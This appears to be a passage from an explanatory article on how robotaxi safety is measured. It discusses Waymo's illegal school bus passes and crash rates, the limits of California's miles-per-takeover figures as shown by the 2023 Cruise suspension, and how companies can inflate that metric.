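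None of the 19 illegal school bus passes involved a collision, so they don't affect any of the crash rates above. In Austin, Waymo's injury crash rate is 84% below the human benchmark, and it has had no crash there with a serious injury. These violations would not have lowered a success rate either, since the cars completed their trips. The passes show that software can repeat the same dangerous mistake across a whole fleet. People also pass school buses illegally, and we would need their rate per mile to tell whether Waymo was worse. The school bus cameras recorded the passes because they capture a specific violation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

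### Miles per takeover

Before driverless taxis had covered much distance, the most widely quoted figure from road testing was miles per takeover. California requires companies that test with a safety driver to report each time the driver takes control because the technology failed or safety required it. For 2022, Cruise reported about 96,000 miles per takeover and Waymo about 17,000.

These figures put Cruise far ahead if they are read as a safety ranking. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. One crash does not show that Cruise was less safe than Waymo, but the takeover figures did not predict the crash.

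A company can raise its miles per takeover without improving the software by testing on quieter streets. It can also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes the test more dangerous. Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers meet the reporting condition. And since nobody knows what would have happened without the takeover, one that prevented a death counts the same as one that was unnecessary.

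Takeovers cannot be counted in a car that has no safety driver. A driverless Waymo can request information from a remote worker in a confusing situation, but these requests are not takeovers. Counting them would measure how often the software is uncertain, not how often it is about to crash.
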